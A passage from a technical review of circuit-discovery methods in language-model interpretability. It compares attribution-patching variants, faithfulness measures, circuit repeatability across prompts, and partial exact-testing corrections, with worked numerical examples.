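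Elimadi instead plots faithfulness against the logarithm of the number of edges, so that going from 10 to 100 edges counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, the area under the curve for a perfect method would be about 10.4 in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's area on IOI was 0.87, or 8 percent of the maximum, because negative scores in small circuits cancelled most of the positive ones in large circuits. If every edge is weighted equally, the area under the same curve is about 94 percent of the maximum.

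The choice of size can also reverse a comparison between models. Elimadi gave one copy of GPT-2 small ordinary further training and another adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. These are the smallest circuits from EAP-IG that reached each level of faithfulness on IOI:

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
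| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

Ordinary training appears to give the smaller circuit if 70 percent is required, but the larger one if 95 percent is required. Elimadi tested only a few sizes, each usually twice the last, so the true size thresholds may be considerably lower than the ones given here.

### The type of ablation

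The choice of replacement values affects both the edge scores and the test of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds: activations from corrupted prompts, average activations, and "optimal" constants trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible. They then tested all the circuits with corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 for EAP with corrupted prompts, 0.28 with averages and 0.29 with optimal constants.

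Mueller and colleagues expected this result, because the first version scores edges under the same conditions as the test. The result therefore doesn't show that corrupted prompts find the mechanism more accurately. The order was reversed in the model with a known IOI circuit, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.78 with averages, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with corrupted prompts. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the three versions had almost the same CMD, between 0.15 and 0.19.

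Hanna and colleagues believe that testing with averages would give similar results, but they did not try it. The results could differ for edges that carry the same signal on both prompts. When the replacement comes from the matched prompt, a circuit can leave out such an edge without performing worse. An average over other prompts may remove that signal and stop the same circuit from working.

The corrupted prompt also determines which behaviour the circuit has to explain. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one turns IOI into the task of preferring the right name to that random name, which differs from producing the right name. Two circuits with a faithfulness of 0.9 may therefore explain different behaviours if their corrupted prompts differ.

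### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in a 2025 competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements over the original methods but no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score.

Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected for the circuit. They dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and replaced greedy construction with integer linear programming, which searches for the best selection under constraints. The resulting CMD scores were within 0.01 of EAP-IG's on eight of the nine combinations the team entered, although Arad and colleagues describe them as especially strong. On the ninth, the colour questions in Llama-3.1, CMD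 was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

The highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from an ensemble that combined gradient scores with a learned mask. Exact patching reached 2.30 and EAP-IG 1.85. Another entry scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the usual test model, but much worse in Qwen-2.5, at 0.57.

Small differences in these tables may not mean much. The colour task has only 50 test questions, and EAP-IG's CMD for Qwen-2.5 on that task was 0.14 in the original MIB results but 0.08 in the competition's. The competition did not compare how much compute the methods needed, and two of the three teams entered only a few of the combinations. The leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the competition.

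### GIM and RelP

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, tested GIM on the same benchmark. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention softmax at twice the normal temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly and keeps the gradients of redundant positions from vanishing. It also holds the LayerNorm scaling factor constant and halves the gradients at products.

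GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, and it beat both on all 11 combinations. It also beat the competition entries on most of the combinations they covered, but not the ensemble on IOI in GPT-2 small. By CMD, GIM was about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, because the CMD ranking ignores sign.

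This also explains how GIM can have the highest CPR despite its large errors on single heads in Zhang and Wang's tests, because its scores can sort edges by sign even when their magnitudes are wrong. But circuits that matched the model at every circuit size would have a CPR of 1, so raising the average from 1.56 to 2.13 does not bring the circuits closer to the model's behaviour.

*RelP* tests the faithfulness of circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 new ones to test them. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which take more computation. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early features often respond to particular words that may not appear in the new examples. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether RelP finds the right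 early components, and they are not comparable with MIB's scores for complete circuits.

### Conflicting results for EAP-GP

Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP, their adaptive-path method, on the same six tasks as Hanna and colleagues. With 97.5 percent of GPT-2 small's edges removed, leaving about 810, EAP-GP's circuit had a faithfulness of 80.1 percent on IOI, compared with 62.4 percent for EAP-IG and 56.9 percent for EAP. The latter two scores are close to the value of about 0.6 that Hanna and colleagues had found for both methods. The differences were much smaller on Greater-Than, where EAP-GP scored 99.8 percent, EAP-IG 97.6 percent and EAP 96.3 percent.

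Zhang and colleagues report that EAP-GP's IOI score sometimes fell when they used more than five steps, and also when they kept 2.8 percent of the edges instead of 2.5 percent. They suggest that the additional steps made the path unstable near the corrupted input, and that the larger circuits included edges that harm performance.

Elimadi obtained the opposite result on IOI. In the copy of GPT-2 small with ordinary further training, the area under the faithfulness curve was −0.97 for EAP-GP and 0.87 for EAP-IG. In the adversarially trained copy, it was −0.70 and 0.60. Building the circuits greedily instead of taking the top edges improved both methods, but EAP-IG more, so disconnected circuits do not explain EAP-GP's poor result.

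The two experiments differ in several ways. Elimadi swapped the names in the corrupted prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used a third name. Elimadi's area gives a lot of weight to tiny circuits, while Zhang and colleagues' 80.1 percent comes from a single, larger circuit size. EAP-GP had no public code, so Elimadi wrote a version in which all edges share one path, and warns that it may contain a bug. The negative area is therefore not good evidence that EAP-GP fails in general. But the reported gain of 17.7 percentage points still has no independent support, so a researcher would need to check it on their own task before spending compute on the additional passes.

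### What faithfulness leaves open

A faithful circuit may still be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues found with their simpler IOI circuit. One proposed check is to ablate the circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this is a good test, because ablating only part of the true circuit often destroys the behaviour. MIB has no automatic test of completeness for its four language models and relies instead on the small model with a known circuit.

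Faithfulness also compares average scores, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, while a circuit has 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest. If the corrupted score is 0, the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though it gives the right and wrong answers equal logits on half the prompts. Comparing the circuit with the model on each prompt would reveal these errors, but neither CPR nor CMD does this.

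## Tests of repeatability

Rerunning a gradient-based method on new prompts for the same task usually gives a partly different circuit. Some edges enter or leave the circuit because their scores are noisy, and many of these changes barely affect the circuit's performance. Rewording the prompts can change the circuit more, and in a few cases there is good evidence that the model processes differently worded prompts in different ways.

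### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index:

*J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them*

If two circuits have four edges each and share three, they contain five different edges between them, so their Jaccard index *J* is 3/5, or 0.6, even though each circuit shares 75 percent of its edges with the other. For two circuits of equal size that share a fraction *p* of their edges, *J = p/(2 − p)*.

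Some overlap between circuits happens by chance, and larger circuits overlap more. Two random circuits that each contain 5 percent of a model's edges have a Jaccard index of about 0.026, while two that each contain half the edges have an index of about 0.33. Overlaps are therefore comparable only between circuits of similar size.

A low index can mean that the scores are too noisy, in which case a larger sample should make the circuits more similar. It can also mean that the model contains several circuits that work equally well, and then each circuit should do the task on the prompts used to find the other. If the model uses different mechanisms for the two sets of prompts, each circuit should fail on the other's prompts. More than one of these explanations can be true.

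### New samples and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A component's exact effect differs between prompt pairs. The quantity of interest is its average effect over all the pairs the task could contain, but a researcher sees only some of them. The selection step then makes a yes-or-no decision from each average, so a tiny change in score can add or remove an edge.

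Suppose two edges at the cutoff have true average scores of 0.050 and 0.048, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.01, five times the true difference of 0.002. The edge with the higher true average then ranks higher only about 58 percent of the time.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and the simpler average of clean and corrupted gradients on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter. They varied:

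- the sample, with 100 datasets drawn from the original with replacement
- the prompts, with newly generated datasets and, except for subject–verb agreement, paraphrases
- the corruption, with random noise of different strengths added to the token embeddings
- the settings, such as averaging scores by mean or median and patching with corrupted or average activations

Méloux and colleagues report highly unstable circuits under nearly all of these changes. When they varied several settings at once on Greater-Than, no method consistently gave more similar circuits than the others. They also computed exact patching scores for every edge on IOI in GPT-2 small. These scores varied a lot between prompts, and the gradient estimates added further variation.

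The variation in exact scores may reflect real differences in how much an edge matters from one prompt to another. Better gradient estimates cannot remove this variation, and only averaging over more prompts makes the mean more certain. Changing the corruption changes the effect that the scores are meant to estimate, so a circuit that differs under a new corruption may be correct for that corruption.

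*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives a cleaner measure of sampling noise. It compares circuits from two separate halves of the same dataset, with the same task, wording and settings. The circuits each contained 5 percent of the model's edges and had a Jaccard index of 0.58, which means that about 73 percent of each circuit's edges were also in the other.

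### Weighting each gradient by the activation's movement

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG gives every point on the path the same weight, even if the activation barely moves in one part of the path and moves a long way in another. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over that step:

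*score = Σ gradient at step k · (activation at step k + 1 − activation at step k)*

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 4 in the second, with gradients of 0.5 and 1.0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 0.75, which gives 3.0. CEAP gives 0.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 3, or 3.5. An edge that scores 3.2 under both methods would rank above this one in EAP-IG and below it in CEAP.

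Wu and colleagues prove that if the metric is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the order of their exact effects, while EAP-IG's score may not. The proof does not cover branches that interact. In the earlier product example, CEAP and EAP-IG both give each activation a score of −3, although the exact effect of each is −6.

One study compared the repeatability of CEAP and EAP-IG circuits on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For each task, it drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample and compared all six pairs of circuits. It kept prompts with different templates separate. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but their faithfulness was comparable.

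Since both methods used the same samples, some of EAP-IG's instability must come from how it computes the scores. The proof alone does not explain this instability, because if EAP-IG misordered two edges in the same way on every sample, its ranking would still be perfectly repeatable. Greater overlap does not show that a method is accurate either, since a method that ignored the prompts and always returned the same edges would have an index of 1.

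Wu and colleagues also looked at faithfulness on single prompts, where it can vary greatly. On one subject–verb prompt, the distance from a perfect faithfulness of 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. Extreme values mostly came from prompts on which the model hardly showed the behaviour. If the model's metric changes by only 0.01 between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the circuit's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two outputs differ by just 0.2. These swings are therefore weak evidence of whether the circuit is missing important edges.

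### Different wording

Wu and colleagues found a separate CEAP circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise in single-prompt scores can't explain this pattern, because it would have reduced the overlap within the groups too. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

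They conclude that a model may use a different circuit for each template, so that no sample of prompts would reveal one comprehensive circuit for the task. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when they patched it on another prompt. But most of their evidence is about how much the circuits overlap, and two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job.

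Rai and colleagues tested this directly by moving circuits between variants of a task. They made 32 variants of IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. The variants differed in things like the number of names or the position of the box the model is asked about. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using EAP-IG circuits with 5 percent of the edges.

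A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the circuit found on the target variant by more than a noise threshold. The threshold was set by resampling the test prompts and measuring how much one circuit's faithfulness changed. Its median was 5.6 percentage points. Transfer worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

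Rai and colleagues treat only the seven two-way failures as evidence of different mechanisms. The table gives three of them.

| Model and change | Found on → tested on | Transferred circuit | Target variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI names | Names → letters | 56% | 83% |
| | Letters → names | 60% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, box position | First → last | 52% | 91% |
| | Last → first | 79% | 97% |
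| Qwen2.5-7B, box position | Third → last | 39% | 93% |
| | Last → third | 96% | 108% |

The strongest case is the change from names such as "Mary" to labels such as "Person X", which failed in both directions in all three models. The Qwen pair is a weaker case because its faithfulness of 96 percent counts as a failure relative to the 108 percent reached by the target's own circuit, even though 96 percent is closer to the model's actual behaviour.

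One-way failures may only mean that one circuit is better than the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that mention the giver first had a faithfulness of 0.89 on prompts with an added filler sentence, while the circuit found on the filler prompts reached only 0.56. The noise threshold does not account for such differences because it keeps the circuit fixed and leaves out the variation from rerunning discovery.

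The problem is worse with plain EAP. Of 59 EAP circuits, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the variant used to find them, and four of these were at or below zero. All 69 EAP-IG circuits were above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. Rai and colleagues warn that transfer between such poor circuits is not evidence about mechanisms. Six of the seven EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small were below 0.3, whereas Hanna and colleagues' EAP circuits for IOI levelled off at about 0.6. The failure rate therefore probably depends on the experimental setup as well as the method.

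### Mixed prompts

Averaging over more prompts reduces noise, but it can also combine two mechanisms unnoticed. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small. The sequence-completion circuit had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit had 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks' prompts reached 0.63 on both tasks. About 27 percent of its edges were in both single-task circuits, 39 percent were only in the IOI circuit, and 32 percent were only in the sequence-completion circuit.

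Even with an unequal mixture in which IOI prompts made up 30 percent of the data, the combined circuit did 88 percent as well on IOI as the circuit found from IOI prompts alone. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness score without being a single mechanism.

To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging their scores. For each prompt, they record which edges account for 99 percent of the total absolute score. They compress each record to 20 numbers, cluster the records, and find one circuit per cluster. In a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

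Clustering was less informative within a task. For the seven pairs with two-way failures, it mostly put the two variants in different clusters, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. Random groups of prompts showed a boundary between the variants for two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

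### Different edges, same behaviour

The 75 copying-task circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues are the best evidence that different edge sets can work equally well. The researchers tested whether Pythia models copy rare and common words with different circuits. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each of four word-frequency bands and three from a mixed control.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands, and the gap was at most 0.032 in any model. Only 21 to 27 percent of edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three runs on a band. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another run's prompts from the same band, its accuracy was 99.0 to 101.7 percent of that on its own prompts, depending on the model.

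Edges that appeared in only one band were not specialised for that band. When added to the edges common to all bands, they improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance.

Transfer was sometimes asymmetrical. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72 percent accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. In the six models where ablation had confirmed separate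 mechanisms, the tests detected differences in both the circuits' edges and their behaviour.

The results may not carry over fully to gradient rankings. ACDC may keep one of two redundant components on one run and the other on the next, but a gradient ranking doesn't involve that choice. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with EAP-IG and found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. However, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's were only 2 to 15 percent accurate in the four larger models, compared with 88 to 96 percent for ACDC's. Larger EAP-IG circuits, which recovered at least half of the models' accuracy, had an advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points on their own band.

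### Gradients that paraphrases share

Spectral circuit analysis, which *Beyond Patching* introduces, tries to make the ranking less dependent on wording from the start. It uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts and average the gradients over each set of five.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer.
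3. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95 percent of the squared size of the 100 averaged gradients.
4. Score each component by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how closely the block's gradients point the same way.

The method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its ranking of heads was about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG. It did better than both on four of the six tasks when the comparison covered at most ten heads.

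The same experiments measured how much paraphrasing changes the gradients. The measure was the typical distance between the gradients of two paraphrases, divided by the typical distance between the averaged gradients of two different prompts. This ratio ranged from 0.13 on one subject–verb task to 0.81 on questions about coloured objects, and was 0.57 on IOI. If the differences between paraphrases are random, averaging over five paraphrases reduces them to about 45 percent of their original size. That may be more than enough for the subject–verb task but too little for the questions about coloured objects.

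The direct test of repeatability would compare circuits from two separate sets of paraphrases, which these measurements do not do. If the model uses different mechanisms for different paraphrases, averaging their gradients may also mix those mechanisms, as it did with EAP-IG on two tasks.

### How many prompts to use and which edges are tied

The number of prompts a ranking needs depends on how close the scores are. Let *d* be the true difference between two edges' average scores and *s* the standard deviation of the difference from prompt to prompt. For *d* to equal two standard errors, the sample must contain

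*n = 4s² / d²*

prompts. If *s* is 0.1, a difference of 0.02 takes 100 prompts and a difference of 0.002 takes 10,000. A few hundred prompts may therefore settle the top of a ranking, while no practical number will order all the edges near the cutoff.

A researcher can certify that some edges would stay in or out of the circuit under resampling. If every score is within ε of its true average, any edge scoring more than 2ε above the highest excluded score belongs in the circuit, and any edge scoring more than 2ε below the lowest included score belongs outside it. For example, if those two scores are 0.048 and 0.050 and ε is 0.01, edges scoring above 0.068 belong in the circuit and edges scoring below 0.030 belong outside it. The scores are not precise enough to place the edges in between.

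To estimate ε, the researcher can store every edge's score on every prompt, resample the prompts many times, and record the largest change in any edge's average each time. The 95th percentile of these changes is a reasonable value for ε. The resampling needs no further model runs, and for GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts it requires storing only about 32 million numbers. Each template is best handled separately, since a combined average can hide an edge that matters in only one of them.

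When the ranking is used to choose edges for further tests, those tests should include all the tied edges. When the ranking alone determines the circuit, one option is to keep the edges that appear in most of several runs. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But it can fail when components are redundant. If each run keeps a different one of three interchangeable edges, none appears in a majority of runs, and the final circuit omits all three.

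None of these checks detects errors in the gradient estimate. A query that feeds a saturated attention weight can get the same low score on every sample, and the certificate would then exclude it from the circuit even if its exact effect is large.

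## Experiments that check or correct only some estimates

An exact test is the surest way to catch a component that attribution patching underestimates on every sample. Testing every component takes too long, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. The simplest plan, testing the highest-ranked components first, has been hard to improve on. A few extra measurements can make the remaining estimates more accurate on average, but they rarely change which components rank highest. Methods that learn where to measure need hundreds or thousands of prompts before their benefits outweigh the work of setting them up.

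### Testing from the top

Testing components in descending order of estimated effect exposes overestimates but misses any important component ranked below the cutoff. Twenty tests per prompt, for example, would not have reached head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. Small effects among the last few components tested are some reassurance, but they don't prove that every untested component has a small effect too.

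### A bound on what the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues devised a diagnostic for this problem. They set aside the top-ranked nodes and apply their subsampling method to the rest, comparing the random subsets that contain a node with those that don't. This gives only a noisy estimate of each node's effect, because the other members of the subsets keep changing. They therefore calculate an upper bound on the effect that the noise could hide. For a threshold θ, a one-sided Welch's t-test (which compares two averages without assuming equal variances) gives the probability of seeing a difference this small if the node's true effect were θ. The bound is the lowest θ that the test rules out for every node.

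Suppose the subsets that contain a node have an average effect of 0.12, those without it average 0.10, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. With 99 percent confidence, the node's effect is below about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01, or 0.043. If the upper limits for all other nodes are smaller, 0.043 is the bound for every node. The confidence level doesn't depend on the number of nodes, because the bound is too low only if the limit for the node with the largest effect is too low, and the chance of that is at most 1 percent.

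Kramár and colleagues set aside AtP\*'s top 1,024 nodes and tested the rest by patching subsets of them. On a single prompt pair where the ranking had missed a large effect, the diagnostic revealed it fairly early. On a dataset with no large missed effect, the bound on missed effects kept falling as they patched more subsets. Running the diagnostic on the dataset took much less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on every prompt pair. They recommend the diagnostic only when missing a component would matter.

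The bound covers only the effect of patching each node alone. In the earlier example of two redundant components, patching both removes the whole behaviour, but a subset that includes each node with 1 percent probability rarely contains both, so each component would get an estimate of only −0.01.

### Correcting only the flagged estimates

Zhang and Wang use the additional compute for second-order corrections instead of exact tests. They calculate the reliability score *R*, which compares the curvature term with the first-order estimate, and add the curvature term only where *R* is at least a threshold τ. Every curvature term they leave out is then smaller than τ times its estimate, so

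*|sum of exact effects − sum of selective estimates| ≤ τ Σ |unflagged estimates| + Σ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6*

If the absolute values of the unflagged estimates add up to 5 and τ is 0.1, leaving them uncorrected adds at most 0.5 to the error of the sum. The last term is the higher-order error, which remains for both flagged and unflagged components.

On IOI in GPT-2 small with a threshold of 0.1, selective correction achieved 97 percent of the full correction's reduction in top-5 error with 28 percent of the compute. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 7 percent of the components in Pythia-410M, 15 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 percent in Gemma-2-2B, and lowered the median error by 10, 24 and 30 percent, respectively. Correcting every attention head lowered it by 72 to 90 percent in the same models. Correcting a small minority of components hardly changes a median, so these results don't contradict the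 one from GPT-2 small. However, they mean that the typical estimate stays nearly as inaccurate as before.

The 28 percent figure is harder to accept. The reliability score contains *δᵀHδ*, the quantity that the correction adds, so anyone who has computed a component's score already has its correction. Zhang and Wang get head 4.11's score by dividing its correction by its estimate.

Their timings for GPT-2 small's edges have the same problem. EAP took 1.6 seconds and the full correction 5.8, and they estimate 1.9 seconds for correcting only the 7 percent of edges above the threshold. That estimate is roughly EAP's time plus 7 percent of the difference, so it omits the time needed to find which edges to correct. Selective correction would save compute if those edges could be flagged with less computation. The existing score could still be useful for deciding where to apply a method that takes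 more compute than a single correction, such as a multi-step correction.

There is some evidence that more accurate scores produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang corrected edge scores in five steps, and the resulting circuits were closer to the model's behaviour than those from EAP and EAP-IG on five of the six combinations of model and task they tested from MIB. On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, the circuit–model distance (CMD) was 0.027, compared with 0.086 for EAP and 0.070 for EAP-IG. But they corrected every edge in isolation, which takes more compute than patching the edge exactly.

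### Errors that components share

An exact test of a component shows both its true effect and the error in its estimate. If other untested estimates have similar errors, one test can improve them too. Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses two patterns in these errors. The errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and each component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task.

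The single-prompt version needs no earlier data. In the main experiments, it had 256 exact tests for each MLP layer:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute estimate into eight equal groups, and test eight random neurons from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. Find the median error in the pilot, where an error is the exact effect minus the estimate.
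4. Test the 192 neurons outside the pilot with the largest absolute estimates.
5. Add the pilot's median error to every estimate that is still untested.

The pilot has to represent ordinary neurons, because they receive the correction. The median suits this purpose because a few huge errors hardly change it. On the same pilot data, the median gave better results than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

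### What the pilot has to earn

The 64 pilot tests could have verified 64 more of the top-ranked neurons. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which the pilot is the better use of them. Let *U* be the untested components, *eᵢ* the error of component *i*, and *A(c)* the total error left in *U* after adding *c* to every estimate:

*A(c) = Σ |eᵢ − c|, summed over U*

The best possible shift is *m*, the median error in *U*, while the pilot supplies an estimate of it, *ĉ*. For *N* components,

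*N × (mean error with verification alone − mean error with Guided-AP) = H − E − C*

where

- *H = A(0) − A(m)* is the benefit of the best shift
- *E = A(ĉ) − A(m)* is the cost of having to estimate it
- *C* is the value of the verification given up, meaning the total error that verification alone would have removed through its exact tests, minus the total that Guided-AP removes through its own

Suppose a layer has ten neurons, numbered by rank, and the budget is four tests. Verification alone tests neurons 1 to 4. Guided-AP uses neurons 4 and 8 as its pilot and verifies neurons 1 and 2. The pilot errors are 0.3 and 0.1, so the shift is 0.2.

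| Neuron | Error of the estimate | Left by verification alone | Left by Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Guided-AP's untested neurons have a total error of 1.9. The best shift, 0.3, would reduce that error to 0.3, so *H* is 1.6. The pilot's shift of 0.2 leaves an error of 0.7, so *E* is 0.4. Guided-AP tested neuron 8 instead of neuron 3, so *C* is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. The gain is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8, which matches the difference between the totals.

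If half the errors had been negative, the best shift would have been close to zero. *H* would then have been close to zero too, and the pilot would have wasted its tests.

The pilot does not need to be large. By the same theorem, the median of a 64-test pilot lies between about the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the errors with at least 95 percent probability. In practice, pilots of 32 and 64 tests did about equally well, and on Gemma-2-9B, sampling at random without the eight groups worked as well as using them.

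### Results on single prompts

With equal running time on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's mean error was lower than that of verification alone by 17 percent on IOI, 26 percent on factual completion and 20 percent on subject–verb agreement. It did better on at least 96 of 100 prompts for each task. The reductions were 11 to 24 percent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3-32B, although only 10 IOI prompts had complete results on Qwen3-32B.

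The reported figures allow a rough breakdown of the gain for subject–verb agreement on Gemma. The best shift reduced the baseline's error by about 21 percent. Estimating the shift lowered that gain by 0.8 points, and giving up verification lowered it by 1.4. Another 1.0 point came from the timing, because verification alone completed fewer tests in the time Guided-AP took.

The pilot had to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the top-ranked neurons and applied it to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma. Neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from ordinary ones.

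A separate comparison on 30 prompts per task included slower methods. Error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects, and times are per layer.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | IOI error | IOI seconds | Agreement error | Agreement seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Verification alone | 1.29% | 2.6 | 0.91% | 1.7 |
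| AtP\*, then verification | 1.29% | 3.5 | 0.90% | 2.6 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 | 0.93% | 132.0 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 0.72% | 1.6 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 69.2 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336 neurons, partly because software can run many exact tests in one batch. In another experiment, a Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact tests, but the researchers ran the products one at a time.

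On IOI, even exact values for the top neurons reduced the error only from 1.47 to 1.29 percent, so most of the error was spread over the thousands of neurons below them. This explains why a single shift could help so much. The shift is of limited use for circuit discovery, however, because adding the same number to every untested estimate leaves their signed order unchanged. Both methods also already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction is more useful for adding up the effects of many neurons, because errors with the same sign accumulate in the total.

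### Learning from earlier prompts

The version for many prompts learns a separate pattern for each component. The researchers tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, always measuring the heads with the largest estimates first, and evaluated the method on 100 new prompts.

They used the measurements in two ways. The first was to choose which heads to verify on each new prompt, according to the predicted size of the error instead of the size of the estimate. This is a form of active learning, in which a system chooses the measurements it expects to be most useful. The prediction is

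*log predicted error = a · log |estimate| + βᵢ*

where the slope *a* is the same for all heads and *βᵢ* is specific to head *i*. A head with few measurements gets a *βᵢ* close to the average for all heads. With five measurements, it lies halfway between that average and the head's own data.

The prediction must be of the error's absolute size, because positive and negative errors cancel in an average. A head whose error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average error of zero, but it needs verification on every prompt. If the predicted sizes are all within ε of the true expected sizes, choosing *B* heads by predicted size adds at most 2*B*ε to the expected total error, compared with the best choice of *B* heads.

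The table shows the change in error relative to verification alone, with equal projected compute for analyzing 10,000 prompts. Negative numbers mean that learned selection did worse.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, 16 tests | Qwen3-8B, 128 tests | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 tests | Qwen2.5-7B, 128 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 12% | 7% | −29% | 12% |
| Factual completion | −20% | 2% | −18% | −2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

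The losses on factual completion came at small budgets, where choosing the largest estimates already found the largest errors. More accurate estimates also did not reliably help find the most important heads. In some IOI settings with 16 tests, learned selection found 3 to 7 percentage points fewer of the top ten heads.

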